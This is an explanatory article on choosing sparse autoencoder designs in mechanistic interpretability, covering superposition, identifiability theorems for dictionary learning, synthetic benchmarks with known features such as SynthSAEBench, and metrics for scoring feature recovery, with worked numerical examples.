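# Choosing a sparse autoencoder's architecture and settings to recover true features

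## What a sparse autoencoder does and what counts as a true feature

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as sums of a few directions, taken from a large collection that it learns during training. It is a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, and is used mostly on language models. Researchers hope that each learned direction corresponds to one piece of information the model represents about its input, such as that the text is in Arabic or that a quotation has just opened. How closely the directions match such information depends on design choices, such as the size of the collection and the number of directions allowed in each sum.

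A sparse autoencoder is useful because a network's own units are hard to interpret. A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and at every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. Few of these numbers, or neurons, track just one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A layer's activations mix many concepts in this way, and nobody has a list of them. A researcher who suspects that a layer tracks a particular concept, such as sentiment, can train a classifier to look for it, but a sparse autoencoder can be trained without choosing the concepts in advance.

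### The assumed make-up of an activation vector

Sparse autoencoders rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) brought this hypothesis into wide use. When a feature is present, it moves the activation vector along its direction, further if the feature is stronger, and the contributions of different features add up. Word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, gave an early example. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

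Written as a formula, the assumption is a recipe for generating activations:

x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

Here x is the activation vector for one token and n is the number of true features. Each dᵢ is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction of true feature i, which is the same for every input. The coefficient cᵢ is the strength of feature i on this input. It is never negative, and it is zero for most features, because any piece of text involves only a few of the things that text can be about. The average number of nonzero coefficients per input is the true L0. Some versions add a constant vector to the sum. A researcher observes only x and must infer both the directions and the coefficients, a problem called sparse dictionary learning.

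A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy network that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it began to store additional ones in directions that were not at right angles.

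Such packing causes interference. If we estimate the strength of feature i by taking the dot product of x with dᵢ, we get cᵢ plus an extra term, cⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ), for every other active feature j. The extra terms vanish only if the directions are orthogonal. They stay small if few features are active and the directions are nearly orthogonal, which is why superposition depends on sparsity. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most k features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log n is enough to store n features and read each one approximately with a dot product. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

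Real networks only partly fit this picture. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. Known counterexamples to the strong version include the days of the week, which several language models arrange around a circle that no single direction can capture. The weak version is hard to refute because it claims so little, so it offers little assurance about any particular layer. Researchers also dispute how much language models rely on superposition.

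### The standard autoencoder

The plain version of the sparse autoencoder has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit is called a latent. For latent j, the encoder computes an activation

fⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ · (x − b) + aⱼ)

where wⱼ is a learned vector of encoder weights, aⱼ and b are learned biases, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the input as

x̂ = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ

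Each vⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j. The set of all m decoder directions is the dictionary, and m is its width. Dividing the width by the dimension of the activation vector gives the expansion factor. Training adjusts the weights, the biases and the decoder directions to minimise, on average over many inputs,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the total activation multiplied by the coefficient λ. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains why the decoder directions must have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, the network could halve every activation and double every decoder direction, which would reduce the penalty without making the activations any sparser.

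For example, suppose the activation space has two dimensions and three true features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Suppose also that training has gone well, so the three decoder directions equal the true ones. Let the encoder weights equal them too, and let each encoder bias aⱼ be −0.1, b be zero and λ be 0.2. If feature 3 appears alone with strength 2, the input is (−1.2, −1.6). Its dot products with the three encoder vectors are −1.2, −1.6 and 2. Adding the encoder bias gives −1.3, −1.7 and 1.9, and the ReLU leaves activations of 0, 0 and 1.9. The reconstruction is 1.9 times the third direction, or (−1.14, −1.52). The squared error is 0.01 and the L1 penalty is 0.38, so the loss is 0.39. An activation of exactly 2 would remove the error but raise the loss to 0.40, so a slight underestimate gives a lower loss under the L1 penalty.

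When features 1 and 3 appear together, each with strength 2, the input is (0.8, −1.6) and the activations are 0.7, 0 and 0.7. The right latents fire, but far too weakly, because the two directions have a dot product of −0.6 and each feature takes 1.2 off the other's reading. This interference is severe in two dimensions, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions most pairs of directions can be much closer to a right angle, which reduces it.

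Two numbers usually summarise an autoencoder's behaviour. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, here 1.5 over the two inputs. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Over the same two inputs it is 0.32, because the second reconstruction is poor.

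### True features and interpretable latents

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for what the network contains and for what the autoencoder finds, which makes it easy to assume that the two coincide. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) define a feature as a ground-truth concept that the model operates on and a latent as a learned direction that may encode one. The true features are the dᵢ in the generating formula. They are known when a researcher has generated the data with a computer program, but hypothetical in a language model. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) formulate this hypothesis precisely, so that the sparse decomposition is unique under stated conditions. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after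 the fact.

An interpretable feature is not necessarily a true one. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. People can check this by reading the texts on which a latent fires, as Bricken and colleagues did for a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. However, the latent did not fire on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a second Arabic latent fired instead, and other latents responded to particular fragments of Arabic characters. These latents are all easy to interpret, but that does not show whether the model has one feature for Arabic script that the autoencoder divided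 up, or several features that a human reader would group together.

A latent can also be interpretable when there is little to recover. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders get similar interpretability scores whether the transformer they are trained on has random or trained weights. Conversely, a true feature may not have a short description in English.

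### From image patches to language models

The underlying idea comes from neuroscience. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) modelled small patches of natural images as weighted sums of learned patterns, and minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns. Olshausen and Field first tried the method on artificial images they had built from known components, including overlapping ones, and it recovered the components. On photographs of natural scenes, it produced localised, oriented patterns much like those that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examined codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, as in superposition. Their method found the weights by solving a separate optimisation problem for each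 image, whereas a sparse autoencoder's encoder computes them in a single pass.

In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture applied the autoencoder version to superposition. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the true features and generated millions of activation vectors, with about five features active in each. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to appear together. They trained a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty and measured recovery by mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), which is the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest decoder direction, averaged over the true features. The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely as long as the penalty coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3, although the researchers had thought it might reconstruct well and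 recover badly. MMCS declined only slowly as the dictionary grew from the true number of features to eight times that number, but larger dictionaries needed stronger penalties.

The numerical range does not apply to other set-ups. In a later retrospective, one of the team's three members regretted dividing the penalty by the number of latents, which made good settings harder to find. The team's results on a six-layer language model were also much less clear than those on the toy data. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions, and the team could not tell whether it had found the right settings. The same member attributed these problems to undertrained autoencoders.

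Two papers applied the method to language models in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. They had GPT-4 describe each latent from sample texts, then scored the description by how well it predicted the latent's activations on other texts. On average the latents scored higher than individual neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, but the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last. Scores for the first five latents of one dictionary ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. When they repeated the procedure on a second transformer with different starting weights, they found a close counterpart of the Arabic latent, and the two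 latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91. This is some evidence that the latent is not just an accident of one training run.

Neither team could compute a recovery score, because neither had true features to compare with. Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time looking for a single number to guide their choices but found none satisfactory. Instead, they read examples, checked how often latents fired, monitored the reconstruction error, and ran tests on toy models whose true features were known.

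### Why good reconstruction does not settle the choices

Anyone training a sparse autoencoder on a new layer has to choose an activation function, a way to enforce sparsity, how many latents may fire at once, how many latents the dictionary should hold, and the form of the encoder. They also have to choose the starting weights, the training data and how long to train. A tempting way to make these choices is to try several settings and keep the autoencoder that reconstructs best.

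A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs perfectly without recovering the true features. This happens in the two-dimensional example if the three latents are replaced with four that point right, up, left and down along the axes. Every point in the plane is a sum of positive multiples of at most two of these directions, so with the biases at zero the reconstruction is perfect whatever features generated the data. Explained variance on the two inputs above rises from 0.32 to 1, but no latent now points along feature 3. The closest has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it.

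Sparsity supplies part of the missing evidence. When feature 3 appears alone with strength 2, the axis latents need activations of 1.2 and 1.6, a total of 2.8, while a latent in the right direction needs only 2. The L1 penalty therefore favours the right direction here, but it can also favour a wrong one. If features 1 and 2 always appeared together with strength 1, a single latent along the diagonal could replace both, reducing the total activation from 2 to 1.41. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) argues more generally that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always occur together.

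Experiments show the same gap between reconstruction and recovery. When the penalty was too weak, the Conjecture autoencoders had low reconstruction error but recovered the true features poorly. On much larger synthetic data, the design that recovered features best in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reconstructed comparatively badly.

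## When true features can be recovered in principle

A sparse autoencoder can recover the true features only if the activations contain enough information to single them out. Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data would leave just one possible answer. For a dictionary, the order of the directions doesn't matter because their numbering is arbitrary. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, also ignore signs, because their coefficients can be negative and flipping the signs of both a direction and its coefficient leaves their product unchanged. ReLU latents cannot be negative, so they do not have this sign ambiguity.

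Without assuming sparsity, the activations never determine the true directions uniquely. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the true directions and c the vector of coefficients, so that an activation vector is x = Dc. For any invertible matrix M, the dictionary DM with coefficients M⁻¹c reproduces every activation vector exactly. Most of these alternatives need many nonzero coefficients per input, so limiting that number rules them out. Whether the limit rules out all of them depends on how the directions are arranged and which features appear together.

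### Features that always fire together

Suppose features 1 and 2 always fire together with the same strength s. Their contribution to the activation vector is s(d₁ + d₂), so no amount of such data can determine more than the sum of the two directions. Any other pair of directions with the same sum fits equally well, as does the single merged latent described in the previous section.

If the strengths of the two features vary independently, their contributions fill a wedge whose edges are the feature directions d₁ and d₂. Any two directions that enclose this wedge can reproduce the data with two active latents per input, the same number as the true pair, so the count of active latents can't be used to identify the true pair. The wedge's edges can be located from the data only if each feature is sometimes much stronger than the other, which is close to firing alone.

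Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, state a formal requirement for recovering true features. For every latent, two randomly chosen inputs must have some chance of sharing that active latent and no other. For every pair of latents, there must also be some chance that one is active on the first input and the other on the second, with no active latent in common. So a narrow set of training texts can hide a distinction that a more varied set would reveal, but no choice of texts can separate features that the model always uses together.

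### Finding the code when the dictionary is known

Recovering the features involves two problems: finding the coefficients, or code, of a given input when the dictionary is known, and the harder one of finding the dictionary. Most of the well-known guarantees about sparse recovery concern the first problem. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews them.

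The basic guarantee uses the spark of the dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If two different codes, each with at most k nonzero coefficients, produced the same input, their difference would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. This is impossible if the spark is greater than 2k, so the code must be unique. Randomly drawn directions in d dimensions almost surely have a spark of d + 1, the highest possible value, so in 768 dimensions a code with up to 384 active features would be unique.

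The three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8) from the earlier example have a spark of 3, so the theorem guarantees a unique code only when one feature is active. If the coefficients cannot be negative, codes with two active features are also unique, because the three wedges between neighbouring directions cover the plane without overlapping. The theorem's condition is stricter than this case requires because it also covers negative coefficients. Since the input determined the code when features 1 and 3 were active together, the autoencoder's poor reconstruction of them was due to its encoder.

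Computing the spark means searching through subsets of directions, which is infeasible for a large dictionary. Mutual coherence, written μ, is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. A set of p directions must be linearly independent if (p − 1)μ is less than 1, because the overlaps are then too small for the others to cancel any one of them. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, which gives a condition due to David Donoho and Michael Elad:

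k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Under this condition, a code with k active features is the sparsest possible, and fast methods can find it, even though finding the sparsest code for an arbitrary dictionary is NP-hard. One such method, orthogonal matching pursuit, repeatedly picks the direction that best matches what remains of the input, refits the coefficients and subtracts the result from the input. Another minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values while requiring exact reconstruction.

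The condition allows very few active features. If μ is 0.15, the right-hand side is about 3.83, so the guarantee covers at most 3 active features. SynthSAEBench, the large synthetic benchmark mentioned earlier, has about 34 per input. Covering 34 would require μ to be below 1/67, or about 0.015, which is often geometrically impossible. For example, Nelson and colleagues ran synthetic tests with 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions. A lower bound that Bruckstein and colleagues quote implies that μ is at least 0.033 for any dictionary of that size, so the guarantee could cover at most 15 active features even with the best arrangement of directions.

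The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary that fails it may still allow recovery. It covers the worst case. The guarantee has to hold for every combination of features and strengths, and a single pair of similar directions determines μ, even if those two features never appear in the same input. Tests by Nelson and colleagues show how much stricter than necessary the condition can be. They used random directions, for which the closest pair would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.2. At that similarity, the condition guarantees recovery with only two or three active features. With 40 active, autoencoders with an improved, iterative encoder reconstructed the data almost perfectly, and separately trained dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 after matching.

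The coherence of a dictionary is a poor pass-or-fail test for practitioners. Nelson and colleagues propose a check that is closer to the data. They combine the sets of latents active on two inputs and test whether the corresponding directions are close to orthogonal, so combinations that never occur do not matter. They prove that if two autoencoders pass this check, reconstruct well and see sufficiently varied data, their dictionaries and codes are nearly the same. Reliable recovery requires this agreement between training runs, but agreement does not guarantee that the learned features match the true ones.

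They also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee a stable code. In one synthetic test, pairs of dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.935, but the sets of latents that a simple encoder activated on the same input had an overlap (intersection divided by union) of only 0.487. Orthogonal matching pursuit on the same dictionaries raised the overlap to 0.914. The dictionaries were therefore good enough to determine the code in most cases, but the simple encoder failed to compute it.

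### Finding the dictionary itself

A large spark does not guarantee a unique dictionary. If two features always fire together, the data do not separate them, even when the dictionary has the highest possible spark. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem on exact dictionary recovery. The theorem's only stated condition on the directions is that the spark exceeds 2k, and it also needs enough variety in the data.

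Early recovery guarantees required extremely varied data. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) discusses one that requires k + 1 samples for every possible set of k active features, which is about 450 million samples for 100 features with 5 active at a time. With thousands of features and dozens active, no dataset could be large enough.

Gribonval and Schnass showed that far fewer samples can suffice if the features fire at random. They studied the dictionary and coefficients that reproduce the data exactly with the smallest L1 penalty, which is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. In their model, each coefficient is nonzero with probability p, independently of the others, and there are as many features as dimensions. They proved that the true dictionary is then very likely to be a local minimum, meaning that no small change improves it,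 provided that its directions are sufficiently incoherent and the number of samples is at least a constant times K log K, where K is the number of features. A training run that starts near the true dictionary would settle there, but one that starts elsewhere could end in a different minimum. In two-dimensional experiments they found no minimum other than the true dictionary, but they did not prove this in general.

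Gribonval and Schnass's incoherence requirement is also demanding. For each direction, the squared cosine similarities with all the others must add up to less than about (1 − p)². For random directions in a high-dimensional space, this sum is close to 1 even without superposition, so a random dictionary tends to fail the requirement. They left open the case that matters for superposition, where there are more features than dimensions. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extended the local result to that case.

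Spielman and colleagues obtained a global result, again for as many features as dimensions, with random coefficients and no noise. They consider the list of one feature's strengths across all the samples, which is mostly zeros. A mixture of two features is nonzero whenever either fires, so its list has more nonzero entries. The sparsest lists one can build from the data therefore belong to the individual features. The argument depends on features firing on different inputs, since mixing two features that always fire together adds no nonzero entries.

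"Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries" proved that on the order of n log n samples determine the dictionary, where n is the number of dimensions. This is essentially the minimum, because every feature has to appear at least once. The paper also gave an efficient algorithm that finds the dictionary from roughly n² log² n samples, if no more than about √n features are active on average. For 768 dimensions, ignoring unknown constants, about 5,000 samples determine the dictionary, and the algorithm needs about 26 million samples and at most 28 active features. Sparse autoencoders often train on hundreds of millions of activation vectors, so the amount of data does not look like the main obstacle. The bigger concern is that the proofs assume independent features and no more features than dimensions, while language models have correlated features and probably more of them than dimensions.

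*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the representations of networks trained as classifiers inherit the spark of the true projection. If that spark exceeds 2k, the sparse variables behind the data can still be recovered from the activations.

An autoencoder may not find the true dictionary even when the data determine it. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 samples from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with 5 active at a time. The spark of such a dictionary is almost surely 81, far above the required 10, and the features fired in many combinations. A standard autoencoder that kept the largest activations reached an average cosine similarity of 0.479 with the true directions. A variant that trains its latents in a fixed order reached 0.814, with less than a third of the reconstruction error. Poor recovery can therefore result from training, which a practitioner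 can change.

### Theorems about sparse autoencoders

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed a simplified autoencoder that has no biases or L1 penalty and uses the same weights for the encoder and decoder. They assumed that the true features fire independently with equal probability, that no two directions have a positive dot product, and that there are at least as many latents as features. They proved that, as the probability that a feature fires approaches zero, the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction error and the activations equal the true coefficients. If the number of latents equals the number of features, this solution is also unique.

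When features are extremely rare, nearly every input that contains any feature contains exactly one. That feature's latent has the correct value, and all the others receive zero or a negative number, which the ReLU sets to zero. When several features are active, they interfere. In one example by Cui and colleagues, three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two nearly cancel, so the input is (0.5, 0.2) and the latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature appears weaker than the first, and the third appears absent. A better encoder would not solve this, because the incorrect code reproduces the input exactly and uses fewer features than the true one.

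The theorem's "extremely sparse" condition requires the average number of active features per input to be well below one. An average of 40 active features out of 4,096 does not meet it. Each feature would be inactive 99% of the time, but an input with only one active feature would almost never occur. The theorem's assumption about dot products is also restrictive, because a space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d directions with no positive dot product between any two. A language model with many times more features than dimensions cannot satisfy it. The experiments exceeded this limit, with 200 features in 20 dimensions, but the average latent still responded to fewer features as the features became rarer, which agrees with the theory.

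Uniqueness can also fail when the dictionary has more latents than there are true features. In the previous section, for example, four axis-aligned latents reconstructed the inputs better than the three true directions did. Practitioners do not know how many true features there are, so they cannot count on choosing the right number of latents.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, drop the requirement that the encoder and decoder share weights. In the same limit of extreme sparsity, they prove that the loss is nearly optimal if and only if the autoencoder correctly reconstructs each feature when it appears alone. With thousands of features, dozens can be on at once even if each is almost always off, so the rarity of each feature does not justify their claim that this limit approximates real networks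 well. Meeting their reconstruction condition also does not guarantee recovery, because the four axis-aligned latents meet it without recovering the true features. They also show that training can get stuck. If one latent activates most strongly for two different features, its decoder direction becomes a weighted average of the two while another latent never fires, and gradient descent cannot leave this state. A dead latent can therefore be a sign that another latent is representing two features.

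### Reweighting the reconstruction error

Cui and colleagues propose a weighted autoencoder for features that are not extremely sparse. Let e be the vector of differences between the true coefficients and the latents' activations. Recovery requires ‖e‖² to be small, but training minimises the reconstruction error ‖De‖², in which the errors of different features can cancel. The weighted autoencoder multiplies the error in each dimension of the activation vector by a weight, which is smaller for dimensions that mix many features. The amount of mixing is unknown, so in the synthetic experiments they used each dimension's variance as a proxy and gave higher-variance dimensions larger weights.

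On synthetic data with fairly dense features, the weighted version recovered the true coefficients more accurately and reconstructed the activations about equally well. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, it raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers, with gains between 0.8 and 6.9 points. The language model result is evidence that the method produces more interpretable latents, but those latents don't necessarily match the true features better. Reweighting also cannot restore information that is missing from the input. In the cancellation example above, the reconstruction error is already zero and stays zero under any weights. If every feature is spread evenly over all dimensions, the variances will be similar and reweighting will have little effect.

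### Directions and firing patterns

The conditions so far depend on how many features are active per input. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a paper from a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, looks instead at the inputs on which a latent fires. It analyses the objective with unlimited data, so unlucky sampling cannot explain a failure. Even then, merging several features into one latent, or splitting one feature among several latents, can be the better solution under this objective. More data or longer training therefore may not always remove these problems.

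The paper also separates recovering a feature's direction from recovering its firing pattern, and shows that neither implies the other. A latent can point in exactly the right direction but miss every weak instance of the feature because its bias is too negative. Another can fire on exactly the right inputs while its direction tilts towards a second feature that is often present in them. The two kinds of recovery coincide only under special conditions, such as when a single feature dominates the inputs on which the latent fires. That condition could hold even with dozens of active features, as long as the others contribute little to the latent's pre-activation. A researcher who knows the true features should therefore check directions and firing patterns separately.

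## Building test data with known features and scoring recovery

The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers measure recovery on activation vectors they generate themselves. They choose the feature directions, decide which features fire on each input and how strongly, and add up the contributions. They then train the autoencoder on only these sums and compare its latents with the directions and firing patterns they chose.

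Many papers build their own small dataset with known features. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 100 random directions in 50 dimensions, with exactly five active in every input. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The features fire independently, about 20 at a time. Results from such different datasets are hard to compare, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench as a larger, common test that includes dependencies between features. Its standard dataset, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions.

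### Generating the activations

The generator starts by drawing a random direction of length 1 for each feature. In SynthSAEBench-16k, 100 steps of gradient descent then push the directions slightly apart. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the remaining overlap by averaging each feature's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature, which gives about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap to a similar degree in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from Google.

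Next, each feature needs a firing rate, the share of inputs on which it is active. Concepts in natural data vary widely in frequency, so SynthSAEBench uses a Zipfian distribution instead of the simpler option of equal rates. The rate falls as a power of the feature's rank, in this case roughly as the inverse square root, from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. The choice of distribution affects how hard the test is, because an autoencoder trains on few examples of rare features, while common ones dominate the reconstruction error.

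If the generator decided separately for each feature whether it fires, all the features would be independent. A method called a Gaussian copula adds correlations without changing the firing rates. For every input, the generator draws one number per feature from a standard normal distribution, with correlations between the numbers of different features. Feature i fires if its number exceeds the threshold

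τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the feature's firing rate and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A feature with a rate of 10% has a threshold of 1.28, because a standard normal number exceeds 1.28 one time in ten. Two independent features with this rate fire together on 1% of inputs. If their underlying numbers have a correlation of 0.5, they fire together on about 3.2% of inputs, but each still fires on 10%. Conjecture's 2022 report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* used an early relative of this method, which turned correlated normal numbers into firing probabilities.

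With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, too many to handle efficiently one by one. SynthSAEBench instead builds each feature's number from 25 random factors that all features share, plus some noise of its own. The resulting correlations between features' numbers are weak, typically about 0.05 in either direction when calculated from the published settings. A positive correlation of that size would raise the joint firing rate in the example from 1% to only about 1.2%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested stronger settings, but the strongest gives a typical correlation of only about 0.08, because the generator shrinks all the shared factors when they account for too much of any one feature. These tests therefore provide little evidence about strongly correlated features.

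The strong dependences in SynthSAEBench come from its hierarchy, which arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees and leaves out the other 5,504. Each tree has a root with four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can fire only when its parent fires, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Siblings are mutually exclusive, just as one animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. If the copula step activates several siblings, the generator keeps one at random and switches off the rest. Each input can therefore activate at most four features in a tree, one at each level.

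These rules lower the children's firing rates. Suppose a parent fires on 10% of inputs and the researcher wants its child to fire on 2%. If the generator activated the child on 2% of inputs and then removed it whenever the parent was absent, the child would fire on only about 0.2%. The generator therefore first activates the child on 20% of inputs, and it raises this figure further to make up for activations lost to siblings.

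Decode Research's guide *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data* warns that the compensation cannot always succeed. In the standard benchmark, for example, the Zipfian rates would require the four children of the last of the 128 roots to fire, combined, more than 1.5 times as often as their parent. Under mutual exclusion, their combined rate cannot exceed the parent's. Anyone who needs exact rates should measure them in the generated data instead of reading them from the settings.

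The generator then draws a strength for each active feature from a normal distribution and replaces any negative value with zero. The average strength declines from 5 for the most common feature to 4 for the rarest, and some features vary more in strength than others. A child's strength also scales with its parent's. If a parent has an average strength of 5 but fires with strength 6, the generator multiplies the child's strength by 1.2.

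Finally, the generator multiplies each direction by its strength, sums the results and adds a small constant vector. About 34 features are active on an average input. The activation vectors have an average length of 28, which matches layer 10 of Pythia-160M. One high-end graphics processor can produce 100 million of these vectors in about five minutes.

### Why the dictionary is narrower than the truth

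Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training autoencoders on this data with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of true features. They reason that autoencoders trained on language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. Nobody has counted a language model's features, so this is an assumption, though a plausible one for large models.

The narrow width makes the task harder because even a dictionary that perfectly matched the 4,096 most common features would cover only about 25 of the 34 features active on an average input. Reducing the reconstruction error then favours latents that combine several features, which is called feature hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend the test against the objection that it penalises an autoencoder for lacking latents, whatever the quality of its design. They say this is the problem they want to solve, because a useful design should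 recover features cleanly even when it cannot represent them all.

A separate test gives the dictionary as many latents as there are true features. Korznikov and colleagues gave their autoencoders 3,200 latents for 3,200 features and set the target L0 to the true value of 20. Poor recovery in this test cannot be due to a lack of latents, which suggests a problem with the objective, the encoder or the training. Running both tests is useful. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let users change any part of the generator, so a result labelled "SynthSAEBench" may not come from the standard data.

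### Measuring recovery

Recovery scores start from the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and each true feature. They differ in how they pair latents with features and in what they average over.

Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), which Conjecture introduced, averages each true feature's similarity with its closest decoder direction. Several features may share the same closest latent, and latents that are not closest to any feature have no effect on the score.

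The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) allows each latent to match at most one feature and each feature to match at most one latent. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the matching with the highest total absolute cosine similarity. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define it,

MCC = (sum of the matched similarities) / min(m, n)

where m is the number of latents and n is the number of true features.

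Uniqueness measures duplication among the latents. Each latent is matched to the true feature with the most similar direction, and uniqueness is the number of different features matched divided by the number of latents.

For example, suppose there are three true features at right angles, e₁, e₂ and e₃, and an autoencoder has learned three latents with directions e₁, e₁ and (e₂ + e₃)/√2. It has recovered the first feature twice and merged the other two. The closest similarities for the three features are 1, 0.71 and 0.71, so the MMCS is about 0.80. For the MCC, one copy of e₁ matches the first feature with similarity 1, and the merged latent matches e₂ or e₃ with similarity 0.71. The other copy of e₁ must match the remaining feature, with similarity 0, so the MCC is about 0.57. The uniqueness is 2/3, because the three latents have only two different best matches.

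An MMCS of 0.80 seems high for a dictionary that isolates only one of the three features. The MCC is lower because the merged latent can be matched to only one feature and the duplicate takes up another match.

Korznikov and colleagues also report the share of true features whose closest latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8. In the example this share is 1/3, which correctly counts only the first feature. With a threshold of 0.7 the share would be 100%, because a latent that merges two features equally has a similarity of 0.71 with both. A threshold of 0.8 rules out equal mixtures, but it still accepts a latent in which one feature has almost three quarters of the weight of the other.

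All of these scores concern directions. To check firing patterns, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector for the true feature with the most similar direction. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which that feature is really present. Recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

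Latent F1 is the average F1 over all latents. In the example, suppose that each feature fires independently on 10% of inputs and that the merged latent fires whenever e₂ or e₃ is present, which is 19% of inputs. As a detector for e₂, the merged latent has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.53, so its F1 is 0.69. If both copies of e₁ fire exactly when e₁ is present, each has an F1 of 1, and the latent F1 is 0.90. The score is high despite the duplicate because two latents may share a best match. If the copies split e₁'s appearances evenly between them, each has a recall of 0.5, and the latent F1 falls to 0.67. Latent F1 is therefore most informative alongside uniqueness and MCC.

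### What the score is divided by

When a dictionary has fewer latents than there are true features, its score can depend heavily on whether the metric averages over all the true features or only over matched pairs. Suppose the true features are again e₁, e₂ and e₃, and the dictionary contains a single latent, e₁. The MCC is 1 because it averages only over matched pairs, and the single pair matches perfectly. The MMCS is 1/3 because it averages over all three features, two of which have no similar latent.

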